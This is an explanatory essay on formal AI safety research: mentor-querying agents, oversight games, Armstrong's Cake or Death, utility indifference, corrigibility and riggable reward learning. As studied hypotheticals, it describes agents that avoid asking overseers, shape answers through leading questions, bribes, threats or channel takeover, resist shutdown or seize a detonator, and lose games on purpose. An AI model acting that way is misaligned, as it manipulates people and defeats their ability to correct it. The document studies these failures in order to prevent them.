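At each step in the 2024 model, the agent sees a situation x and either chooses an action y or asks the mentor. If it asks, it takes the mentor's action. Let μ(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Over T steps, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product

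μ(x₁, y₁) × μ(x₂, y₂) × … × μ(x_T, y_T)

An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

The agent never observes these probabilities. After a safe drive, it can't tell whether the risk of a crash was one in a million or one in ten, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is

R_T = mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe − agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe

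The aim is that, as T grows, zero becomes the limit of both the expected regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks.

### When a situation counts as familiar

The agent relies on an assumption called local generalization, which is that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe as the right answer in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

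where L limits how quickly the risk can change. Suppose a radiologist has told an AI system to leave a 3 mm spot on an X-ray alone, and the next patient has a 3.1 mm spot. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, reusing the radiologist's answer adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe.

The method works roughly like this:

1. The agent keeps a list of rules that the mentor might be following, and gives each a weight.
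2. In each new situation, it draws a rule at random, favouring those with high weights. That rule proposes an action.
3. It looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If even that one is too different, it asks and copies the mentor.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
5. At random moments, it also asks whether or not the situation is familiar, and lowers the weight of every rule that disagrees with the mentor's answer.

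Step 3 ignores cases in which the mentor chose something else. If the radiologist wanted a biopsy of a very similar spot, that doesn't suggest that leaving this one alone is safe. The random questions make mistakes rare, and the familiarity check limits how much harm each mistake can do. The check doesn't use the agent's stated confidence, so the agent can't get permission to act by exaggerating it.

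### What Plaut and colleagues prove

Let n be the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Plaut and colleagues prove these upper limits:

expected regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

expected number of questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

The regret approaches zero as T grows. The number of questions grows more slowly than T, so the share of steps with a question also approaches zero.

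With one feature and a million steps, the agent might choose differently from the mentor about 100 times, each time adding at most about 1 in 10,000 to the risk, or about 1 in 100 in total. Over a billion steps, it might do so 1,000 times, but each time would add about 1 in a million, or 1 in 1,000 in total. The limit on questions would fall from 10% of steps to about 3%.

The added risk depends on the planned length of the run and doesn't shrink during it. An agent with a longer planned run uses a stricter test of familiarity from the start.

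### What happens without the conditions

Besides local generalization, the proof requires the agent to know a class of rules that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. One measure of the class's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class has a matching rule for every possible pattern of answers. A finite VC dimension is enough if new situations are not concentrated too heavily in a small region. If an adversary can choose the exact situations, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement.

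Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complex, any agent that asks on a share of steps approaching zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. For example, if the possible situations fall into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own right action, and the mentor's answer in one reveals nothing about the others, an agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. With L = 1 and situations spread evenly between 0 and 1, each wrong guess adds about 1 in 40,000 to the risk on average. The agent would guess wrongly about 450,000 times, which leaves it roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

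Without local generalization, an agent can make a fatal mistake even when the mentor follows a simple rule. Suppose the mentor brakes in only one of those sections, where failing to brake is always fatal. If the agent asks about only a small share of the sections, it will probably miss the dangerous one and eventually drive through it without braking.

### Earning reward as well as staying safe

The 2024 paper is only about avoiding catastrophe. In the 2025 sequel, the agent also has to earn reward, and its actions affect which situations it faces next. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's regret by comparing its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the mentor would have gone to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the regret is T − 1, nearly the maximum.

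In the proof, any departure from the course the mentor's actions would have produced counts as a catastrophe. If the agent departs with probability at most p during a run of T steps, and can earn at most 1 per step, it loses at most about pT in total, or p per step. The first paper's method makes p approach zero. Plaut and colleagues can define catastrophe this way because the agent never observes the risks, so its behaviour and the guarantee are the same for every risk function that satisfies local generalization.

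They prove that the average reward lost per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both fall at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. To their knowledge, this is the first such guarantee for an agent that faces irreversible choices and an unlimited number of possible situations.

### What the mentor and the measure of similarity must provide

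The agent learns to act as the mentor would, without learning a reward function, so the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. A mentor who causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 decisions has a 14% chance of making 20,000 decisions without causing one, and an agent with almost no regret could do about as badly. Plaut and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe. They also cite a 2019 result by Kosoy that an agent can eventually outperform a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But that method requires a finite number of possible situations and hypotheses about the world.

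The mentor must also be available at every step and follow a fixed rule. The model doesn't cover a radiologist who judges the same spot differently when tired, or someone who changes their mind about what they want.

The agent must measure distances correctly, though it doesn't need to know L or which features make situations similar. In the X-ray example, if the risk rises sharply above 3 mm, a measure based only on size would wrongly treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm as similar. The agent would then act without asking, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the mistake. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

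The AI needs to ask far more questions when situations have many features. By the 2025 formula, with constants left out, it would ask on at most about 3% of a million steps with one feature and 53% with ten. With ten features, the limit would fall to 10% only after 10²² steps. These are worst-case limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of existing examples could improve them significantly. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

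### When the agent learns whether to ask

In the mentor model, designers write the rule for asking, whereas in *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the agent learns from rewards whether to ask. An already trained model proposes an action, and a control layer around it decides whether to act or ask. At the same time, a person decides whether to trust the agent or check its action.

| | Person trusts | Person checks |
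|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The person can replace the action or shut the system down |

The person can intervene only if the agent asks, so the agent's incentives matter. Overman and Bayati study games that have a potential function Φ. Whenever either side changes its behaviour, the change in its own expected reward equals the change in Φ. The person's expected reward is then

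V = Φ + U

where U depends only on the agent's behaviour. The "ask-burden" assumption is that U doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to acting:

U(act) ≥ U(ask)

Roughly, this assumes that the person benefits from being asked only through its effect on the outcome. Under this assumption, whenever the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the person can't lose by it. This is because the agent's gain equals the rise in Φ, and U doesn't fall, so V can't fall either.

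The assumption fails if the agent gets a private bonus for acting. Suppose acting instead of asking lowers both sides' payoffs by 1 but gives the agent a bonus of 3. The agent gains 2 overall, so Φ rises by 2. The person loses 1, so U must fall by 3. Lovén and colleagues' agent has this kind of incentive because it gains from acting without approval.

Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result. If each side's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, the agent's switch to acting can lower the person's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 40. This is weak protection, because if the shared reward is between 0 and 1 per step, its discounted total is at most 100.

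In another version, the person can only allow the action or shut the system down. Overman and Bayati derive the ask-burden assumption for this version by assuming that the person values continuing at least as much as the agent does. This excludes cases where the agent values continuing more than the person does, which are the cases where a person would most want the agent to ask.

The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the two sides the same reward, but then the theorem is trivial, because whatever benefits one side benefits the other. Overman and Bayati used a shared reward in a simulation. They trained an agent to cross a 15-by-15 grid, then marked a random quarter of the open squares as forbidden. The penalty was 50 for entering a forbidden square, 0.1 for asking and 0.05 for checking. If the agent asked and the simulated person checked, the system took a random safe action.

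The agent learned to ask near forbidden squares, and the simulated person learned to check there. Violations fell to zero, although the agent took a longer route. Both learned by trial and error, with many violations early on, so they need to train somewhere safe. Overman and Bayati also warn that the agent may learn not to ask if the person doesn't understand the task and can respond only by stopping the agent.

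A large penalty doesn't necessarily rule out a small risk, either. In a 2026 revision, Overman and Bayati prove that the best joint policy is safe if the penalty for a violation is greater than

(cost of asking + cost of checking) / [(1 − γ)η]

where every unsafe policy has at least a probability η of causing a violation. With the simulation's costs and γ = 0.99, η would have to be more than 0.3. The proof therefore doesn't cover an unsafe policy with a 10% chance of a violation.

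### When a request for help is ignored

An agent may fail to ask even if it shares the person's goal. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to make a fast grasp. Its sensors show that a damaged shelf will give way, but the operator can't see this. The operator knows how much they value speed and safety, but the robot doesn't.

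For this operator, the grasp is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. They think there is a 30% chance of damage, so they expect a value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the grasp go ahead. If the operator doesn't treat a request for help as a warning, asking incurs a penalty of 100 and changes nothing, so the robot acts without asking even though it knows the grasp is dangerous.

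Suppose both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then learns from a request that the shelf is damaged, and stops the grasp. The robot assigns a 50% probability to the operator having these values, and otherwise expects them to want the grasp anyway. Asking about a damaged shelf avoids an expected loss of 0.5 × 840 = 420, for a penalty of 100. By Tong's formula, the robot should ask whenever the probability that the operator has these values is above 100/840, or about 12%, however rare the operator thinks hazards are. If requests don't serve as warnings, the operator steps in only when they already think damage is more than 34% likely.

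Over repeated rounds, accidents could teach the operator to be more careful, but the first accident may be irreversible, and each grasp from the damaged shelf has a 90% chance of toppling the stack or dropping the item. The robot could instead keep asking when it finds a hazard, even if the operator ignores the first request, so that they take later ones seriously. This depends on the robot not asking when the shelf is sound. If it asked before every grasp, the operator would still think there was a 30% chance that the shelf was damaged and let the grasp go ahead.

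## Cake or Death: an agent that gains by not asking

Tong's robot may stay silent because its operator would ignore the request. An agent can also avoid asking a question, even when asking carries no penalty, because it expects an answer that would lower its score. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with a thought experiment named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard.

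An agent is unsure whether it should bake people cakes or kill them. It gives a 50% probability to each of two reward functions (Armstrong calls them utility functions). Under the first, each cake is worth 1 and deaths are worth nothing, while under the second, each death is worth 1 and cakes are worth nothing. The agent can either bake one cake or kill three people. It can first ask its programmer which function is right, with no penalty for asking, and it will fully accept the answer.

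The same problem could affect any agent that learns values while it works. Such an agent needs some values to act, and those values may influence what it prefers to learn next. Armstrong calls this problem motivated value selection.

### Judging a future self by present values

Armstrong's agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ over worlds P(world | action) × [Σ over R P(R is right | world) × R(world)]

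A world here is everything that actually happens, including whether the agent asks and what the programmer answers.

The naive version of the problem comes from a small change to this formula. It replaces P(R is right | world) with P(R is right | action), which is the agent's belief before it hears the answer. The agent can't predict the answer, so this is 0.5 for both reward functions. If the programmer says "cake", the agent will bake one cake, which it currently values at 0.5. If the programmer says "death", it will cause three deaths, which it currently values at 1.5. The two answers are equally likely, so

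value of asking = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1

If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. It therefore doesn't ask.

The agent mistakenly judges its future self by its present values. Once the programmer has said "cake", the agent will value a cake at 1, but the calculation still counts it as 0.5. With the original formula, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. Armstrong warns that the error is obvious in this small example but easy to make elsewhere without noticing.

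### Foreseeing the answer

Correcting the formula doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the agent has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer would say "cake". Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and it can still cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it again avoids the question.

The agent can gain by not asking even if it isn't certain the answer will be "cake". If it expects "cake" with probability p, asking is worth p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. When p is above 75%, this is less than the 1.5 it expects without asking. If the agent could instead make three cakes or cause one death, and foresaw "cake", asking would raise its expected value from 1.5 to 3. It would then give up anything worth less than 1.5 to get the answer. Armstrong points out that such a sacrifice could be very painful for people.

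The standard result that a free answer never has negative value doesn't apply here, because the right values depend on whether the agent asks. A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post *Cake, or death!* raised this point, arguing that an agent that knows the programmer would say "cake" should conclude that it is already in the "cake" world. The reply was that an agent that doesn't ask is in a third world, where nobody has answered. The commenter then observed that the problem seems to disappear if each world's description also includes what would happen under each of the agent's possible strategies.

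Another of Armstrong's posts, *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified* (2014), compares the agent to a child who wants to steal a cookie. The child strongly suspects that any parent would forbid it, so doesn't ask. If stealing is worth 1 before a parent forbids it and −1 afterwards, this behaviour is consistent. Armstrong objects that values shouldn't depend on whether the child asks. Commenters replied that children may expect a harsher punishment for disobeying a direct order, and that many moral systems treat such disobedience as an additional wrong. Armstrong agreed that the example was imperfect.

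### Ways to shape an answer

An agent that wants a particular answer can also ask in a way that makes it more likely. Armstrong lists several methods that a sufficiently advanced agent could use:

- choosing which people to ask about which subjects
- waiting until someone is particularly tired or particularly alert
- using ambiguous wording, or a term that the person understands differently
- asking leading questions or choosing convenient hypothetical examples
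- bribing or threatening the person
- taking over the communication channel and supplying the answers itself.

An agent that has to generalise from simple cases can present the one that leads to the conclusion it prefers. Armstrong illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which people tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train towards one person and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. Armstrong's 2014 post *Proper value learning through indifference* adds that even the order in which an agent processes evidence could influence what it learns. Programmers might not notice, because the agent may predict the effect better than they can.

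Armstrong's post *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* (2016) gives the agent even more control. The world contains 100 people called Harry, who would answer "cake", and one called Gertrude, who would answer "death". The agent can choose whom to ask, and before asking, it also creates the next 1,000 people. If it had to ask someone at random, it could make all 1,000 Gertrudes, which would raise the chance of hearing "death" from about 1% to about 91%.

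### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's proposed remedy copies a rule about ordinary evidence. An agent that uses Bayes's rule can't expect an observation to make it more confident of a hypothesis on average. If h is the hypothesis and the observation is either o or not-o, then

P(h | o) P(o) + P(h | not-o) P(not-o) = P(h)

Conservation of expected ethics requires the same of values. For every reward function R and every action a,

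average P(R is right) after a = P(R is right) now

The agent can still learn. If it considers both answers equally likely, asking will move the probability that cakes are right from 50% to either 0 or 100%, but the average remains 50%. If it already knows that the programmer would say "cake", it must give cakes a probability of 100% without asking. It will then bake a cake whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

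Here are the values of both choices in each version:

| Version | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Naive formula, answer unknown | 1 | 1.5 |
| Corrected formula, answer unknown | 2 | 1.5 |
| Corrected formula, agent foresees "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| Same, with conservation of expected ethics | 1 | 1 |

The rule also applies when the agent is only partly sure of the answer. If it expects to hear "cake" with 80% probability, it must give cakes a weight of 0.8 before it asks. Without asking, its best option is to bake a cake, worth 0.8, since three deaths would be worth only 0.6. Asking is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so it asks. With its weights still at 50/50, it would have valued three deaths at 1.5, more than the 1.4 from asking, and would not have asked.

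### "The moral option is the hard one"

Armstrong found that the rule fails for statements that combine values with ordinary facts. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. If its values are evenly split between the two, it expects to make three of the easier one, worth 1.5.

Now the agent expects a reliable source to say that the hard option is the moral one. It would prefer not to listen, because after hearing this it would make one unit of that option and earn 1. If it expected to hear that the easy option was the moral one, it would be eager to listen, because it could then earn 3.

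The agent's behaviour satisfies conservation of expected ethics in both cases. The statement treats cakes and deaths alike, so until the agent learns which is hard, it still gives each a 50% chance of being right. What changes is the connection between value and difficulty. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact h:

average P(R is right | h) after a = P(R is right | h) now

If h is "deaths are easy", the agent knows that listening would lead it to conclude from h that deaths are wrong. The stronger rule requires it to draw that conclusion even if it doesn't listen. It will choose the hard option either way, so it has no reason to avoid the source.

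Armstrong first described this problem in the 2014 post *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, where the agent would rather manipulate or murder the speaker than hear the statement. A reader objected that ordinary bad news also lowers expectations, yet a rational agent doesn't try to avoid it. Armstrong replied that agents of this kind lack that protection unless the designer adds it. This agent gets a higher score by refusing to listen, because its score still gives the easy option half its value, whereas refusing to read a bank statement doesn't make anyone richer.

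Armstrong doesn't know how to design an agent that obeys the stronger rule for every fact, and suspects that the rule may be too strict to be useful. A designer might also want a new agent to seek out values, but adding a reward for this would again give the agent a reason to avoid some answers. For example, it might avoid someone who could make it doubt what it had already learned.

The simpler form of the rule also permits some terrible ways of asking. Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, imagines a robot that rewires people at random to answer one way or the other. If the robot began at 50/50, its average belief stays there. The same is true if it works out what people would say and rewires them to say the opposite. The stronger form could exclude both methods if h included facts such as "this person would have said 'cake' if left alone", though the designer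 would have to define "left alone". Given such a fact, an honest question and a random rewiring lead to different average beliefs, which the stronger form forbids.

### An agent with nothing to gain from a change of values

Armstrong's alternative is to make the agent indifferent to changes in its values. The idea began in *Utility indifference*, where Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turned against people. This threat might only motivate the AI to seize the detonator first. The AI would have no such motive if it had nothing to lose from the explosion.

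*Proper value learning through indifference* explains the method with a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and considers a donation to Oxfam a tenth as valuable. To persuade the donor to switch to Oxfam, someone else could give £9 to the malaria charity. The donor would then get £9 worth of good from that donation and £1 worth from the donation to Oxfam, exactly as much as before.

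A designer can compensate an AI directly in reward. When its reward function changes from u to v, its total score becomes

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | something blocks the change) + earlier compensation

The second term subtracts what the agent expects to gain under its new values, and the third adds back what it would have expected under the old ones. In Cake or Death, the agent expects 1.5 before asking. If the answer is "cake", it expects to earn 1 and receives 0.5 in compensation. If the answer is "death", it expects to earn 3 and loses 1.5. Its total is 1.5 either way, so it has no reason to prefer either answer.

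Armstrong defines what would have happened without the change by sending the instruction through a random process that almost always lets it through. The 2014 post suggests a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance that the process blocks it. Armstrong proves that the agent will pursue u until the change and v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or causing the change.

If the compensation subtracts the expected value of v, the agent has no incentive to resist or seek the change from u to v. The 2014 post first considers subtracting what the changed agent would achieve by its old values. But under that rule, if v is u minus 10, the agent will behave the same after the change and score 10 lower, so it will resist. If v is u plus 10, it will sacrifice up to 10 to bring about the change.

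*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the method to a robot at a concert venue. At the door, the robot is meant to give wristbands to people it thinks are old enough to drink, and it loses a point if a human check finds a mistake. Later, at the bar, it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. The checks cover only 1% of visitors. Judging people by their appearance would earn the robot about 0.50 points per visitor, but giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99, so it does that.

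If the robot receives compensation when it moves from the door to the bar, giving out extra wristbands no longer raises its total score, so it gives them only to people who look old enough. This change doesn't require understanding the whole reward function, which Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a major advantage of indifference methods.

### What indifference costs

Compensation that stops an agent from gaining by steering an answer also removes its reason to ask. In the ordinary version of Cake or Death, where the agent can't predict the answer, asking raises its expected score from 1.5 to 2. With compensation, the score stays at 1.5, so the agent wouldn't ask if doing so lowered its score even slightly. Armstrong describes this trade-off in *Learning values versus indifference* (2017). An agent with ordinary uncertainty about its values has an incentive to protect its ability to learn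 but also to influence what it learns, while an indifferent agent has neither incentive. Armstrong tried to keep the first incentive and remove the second by equalising the agent's expected scores under each set of values, but couldn't get this to work.

Armstrong had earlier argued that starting from indifference was safer, because nobody knows how an AI with a strong desire to improve its values would act on it. A designer could then add a separate, adjustable motive to learn. The AI would no longer be exactly indifferent, but Armstrong expects the added motive's effects to be easier to estimate than those of a motive built into the whole system.

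The agent also has no reason to preserve the mechanism that changes its values. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) give the example of an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery. Under their version of indifference, the agent won't accept even slight inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the agent's shutdown button. Soares and colleagues, Armstrong among them, say that Armstrong's version avoids this failure. Yet Armstrong's paper lists neglect of the updating mechanism as a problem, though perhaps one that a small change could fix.

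Indifference also makes the agent shortsighted about its future values. Suppose an assistant cares only about price today but expects its owner to make it care about comfort from tomorrow. It would give up any amount of tomorrow's comfort to save a penny today. Armstrong accepts that this may be undesirable but says indifference requires it.

Soares and colleagues found that compensation can even encourage an agent to have itself shut down. Their agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. But it can build an arm that presses its shutdown button after tails. The compensation for a shutdown equals the agent's expected reward given that the button isn't pressed. Once the arm exists, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the compensation is 10 and the agent gets 10 whichever way the coin lands.

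Calculating the compensation after the coin has landed would remove that advantage, because an agent that has seen tails can no longer expect 10. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version of this, which calculates the compensation only when the agent reaches the shutdown button. But the agent may still have a reason to avoid the button or turn itself into an agent without one. Soares and colleagues suggest that reasoning about what would have happened otherwise might fix the coin problem, but leave the details to later work.

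### Who may change the values?

A commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* objected that an indifferent agent wouldn't resist a saboteur, and that people would force-feed it values instead of letting it learn. Armstrong replied that the agent is indifferent only to changes made through an approved process, such as certain conversations with certain people, and would resist all others. This restriction protects the agent from an outsider who tampers with its memory, but not from a corrupt programmer who uses the approved process.

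Another commenter argued that indifference is equivalent to giving the agent a false belief that the change will never happen. Armstrong answered that the agent's beliefs remain accurate and only its motives change. Both points have some support. Armstrong and O'Rourke later proved that if an agent can't affect the probability of an event, giving it a fixed reward whenever the event happens makes it behave as if the event were impossible. The agent's beliefs are still accurate, but it may plan just as badly as an agent with the false belief.

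The same commenter asked why the agent shouldn't treat people's values as facts to discover. In an ordinary Bayesian model, a person says something is bad because they don't want it. Threatening the person may change their answer, but an agent that understands the threat won't take the new answer as evidence of what they want. A commenter on *Learning values versus indifference* gave a similar example, in which an AI learns about morality from button presses. The AI will press the button itself if it thinks the presses make something moral, but not if it treats morality as one possible cause of the presses.

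Armstrong worries that somebody must specify those values. A rule such as "something is bad if a person says so" lets the agent avoid a verdict of "bad" by killing everyone who might give it. Defining badness by what people would say "freely, unpressured and unmanipulated" requires defining those words. The commenter thought it would be enough to describe one situation without pressure and let the agent infer what people would say there. Later work calls a learning process uninfluenceable if facts outside the agent's control determine the right answer.

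Even then, the designers might choose the wrong facts. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what provides it. Its programmers assume they can correct it by expressing their dissatisfaction. But the agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resists being turned off because that would stop it drugging them. An indifferent agent would at least let its programmers replace that goal through the approved process.

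## The child and the two parents: choosing whom to ask

In Cake or Death, the agent can gain by staying silent. An agent that can ask more than one person can also gain by asking the one whose answer it prefers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child treats the first answer from either parent as final. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so a child who hears "banker" can expect a reward of 10, while one who hears "doctor" can expect a reward of 1.

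Suppose the child already knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", and it asks the mother. By choosing which parent to ask, the child has chosen its own career, even though it appears to be learning. The restaurant recommender described earlier also chose whom to ask, but its teachers all wanted the same thing, so its choice affected only how well it learned.

An agent can also rig the answer when it asks only one person. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password. The algorithm has a reason to tell the user the password, because a correct entry indirectly earns it reward.

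### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

A learning process, in this theory, is a rule that turns a complete history h (everything the agent did and observed) into a probability for each reward function, P(R | h). The child's rule gives the banker function a probability of 1 after "banker" from either parent, and 0 after "doctor". For any policy π, one can then work out the average reward function that the agent will end up with:

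average under π = Σ over h P(h | π) × [Σ over R P(R | h) × R]

Averaging two reward functions means averaging the scores they give to each outcome. The process is unriggable if, from any point in the history, the agent's choice of policy cannot change this average, and riggable otherwise. Unriggability is nearly the same requirement as the simpler form of conservation of expected ethics.

Uninfluenceability is stricter. Let μ stand for the facts about the world, including what each parent would say. A process is uninfluenceable if some rule P(R | μ) determines the right reward function from those facts alone, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about them:

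P(R | h) = Σ over μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The agent can discover facts of this kind but can't change them, so every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

The child's rule can meet either definition or neither, depending on what the child believes before it asks:

| The child's belief about the parents | Average after asking the mother | Average after asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
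| They agree, and both answers are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

When the parents always agree, the child is finding out a fact, and it makes no difference whom it asks. When their answers are independent, the child can't predict which parent will give the convenient answer, so it can't shift the average answer either way. But its choice still decides the outcome when the parents happen to disagree. A child who asks the mother becomes certain of one career and a child who asks the father becomes certain of the other, though no fact about their world could make both right.

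### Deliberately losing at chess

An agent can exploit an unriggable process even when it can't predict which answer it will get. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a chess game. On heads, it plays white and earns 1 if white wins; on tails, it plays black and earns 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours.

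Each reward function has a 50% chance of applying whether or not the agent swaps them, so the average stays the same and the process is unriggable. But the swap reverses the connection between the agent's colour and its goal. An agent playing white then earns its point when white fails to win, and an agent playing black earns its point when white wins. Losing is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and then loses on purpose.

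Armstrong and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to narrow the gap between the two definitions. If the set of possible worlds is rich enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history. The counterpart can depend on very odd facts, though. For the child with independent parents, one such counterpart works like this:

- If both parents would say "banker", the right function is 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor.
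- If both would say "doctor", it is 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker.
- If they would disagree, it is half of each.

A child who hears "banker" from one parent doesn't know what the other would say, so the child averages the first and last of these functions. The average is exactly the banker function, so the child behaves as before. The chess agent would also still throw its game. An uninfluenceable process stops an agent from changing the answer, but designers still have to make sure the answer depends on facts people care about.

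### Giving up reward for certain

A riggable process can lead to behaviour that is bad by every standard the agent might adopt. Suppose the mother would say "banker", the father would say "doctor", and asking the mother incurs a penalty of 1 whichever career is right.

| | Scored as a banker | Scored as a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Asks the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by one point in both columns, but the child's choice of parent also determines which column applies. So the child compares 9 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, and asks the mother.

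Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of reward in this way. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy accept such a loss. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another, preserving averages and leaving the rest of the learning process unchanged. Without the penalty, for example, the child loses nothing by asking the mother, yet the process is just as riggable. A designer who tests an agent with one set of rewards and sees no such loss therefore can't conclude that the process is unriggable.

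### Three mistakes on a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues put the example on a grid of 12 squares to see what agents would learn to do. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. A pile of money lies directly north and a stethoscope directly south. The agent asks a parent by entering their square, and the first answer determines its reward function. The banker function gives a reward of 10 for the money, the doctor function gives 1 for the stethoscope, and every move subtracts 0.1. If the agent never asks, each function keeps a weight of one half.

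The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. Armstrong and colleagues ran it 1,000 times for each setup. They also trained a comparison agent for which the right answer was always what the mother would say, and used that answer to calculate each agent's true reward.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | True reward | Comparison agent |
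|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but unknown | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The first agent asks a pointless question. It knows that the mother would say "banker", but its learning rule counts her answer only after she gives it. If it went straight to the money, it would count the 10 points at half their value and expect 4.9. So it walks to the mother and back, which takes five moves instead of one. The detour loses 0.4 under both reward functions, so the agent is certain to get less reward, even without a special penalty.

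The second agent avoids a question, as in Cake or Death. It knows that either parent would say "doctor", so asking would leave it with at most 0.7 after the walk to the father and back. By not asking, it keeps half its weight on banking and can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 from the money. Since both parents would have told it to become a doctor, the money is worth nothing, and it ends up with −0.1.

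The third agent has no favourite answer and asks the father because he is closer. It expects either 9.7 or 0.7, for an average of 5.2. But half the time the mother would have disagreed, and then it earns −0.3. Its true average is

(9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3) / 4 = 2.45

This last figure depends on treating the mother as right. If the father were the authority, the same behaviour would be ideal. So the result is weaker evidence of a mistake than the other two, but it shows that convenience can determine whose values an agent adopts when the designer hasn't said whose answer counts.

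### What the mother would have said

Armstrong and colleagues explain their remedy with three instructions about a message in an envelope. If an agent must maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't affect the message. If it must maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the message itself. If it must maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, it can still put its own message in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so because it learns nothing about what the person would have written.

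The general method starts with any learning process and a fixed policy π₀. The right reward function is the one that the process would have produced if the agent had followed π₀, whatever the agent really does:

P(R | μ) = Σ over h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

On the grid, π₀ is to go east three times, which leads to the mother. If the comparison agent already knows what she would say, it acts on that immediately. If it doesn't know and the parents' answers are independent, it makes the longer trip to ask her. If the parents are sure to agree, it asks the father, because he is closer and his answer reveals hers. Unlike the indifferent agent in the previous section, it therefore still has a reason to ask.

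The same paper gives an algebraic correction that makes any learning process unriggable by adding and subtracting reward functions as the agent acts. Suppose the mother always says "banker", the father is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", and the default is to ask the mother. If the agent asks the father and he says "doctor", its corrected reward is 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor. If he says "banker", it is 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor, which rewards the agent for doing badly as a doctor. These two rewards average to the banker function, which is what asking the mother would give, but neither matches the father's answer.

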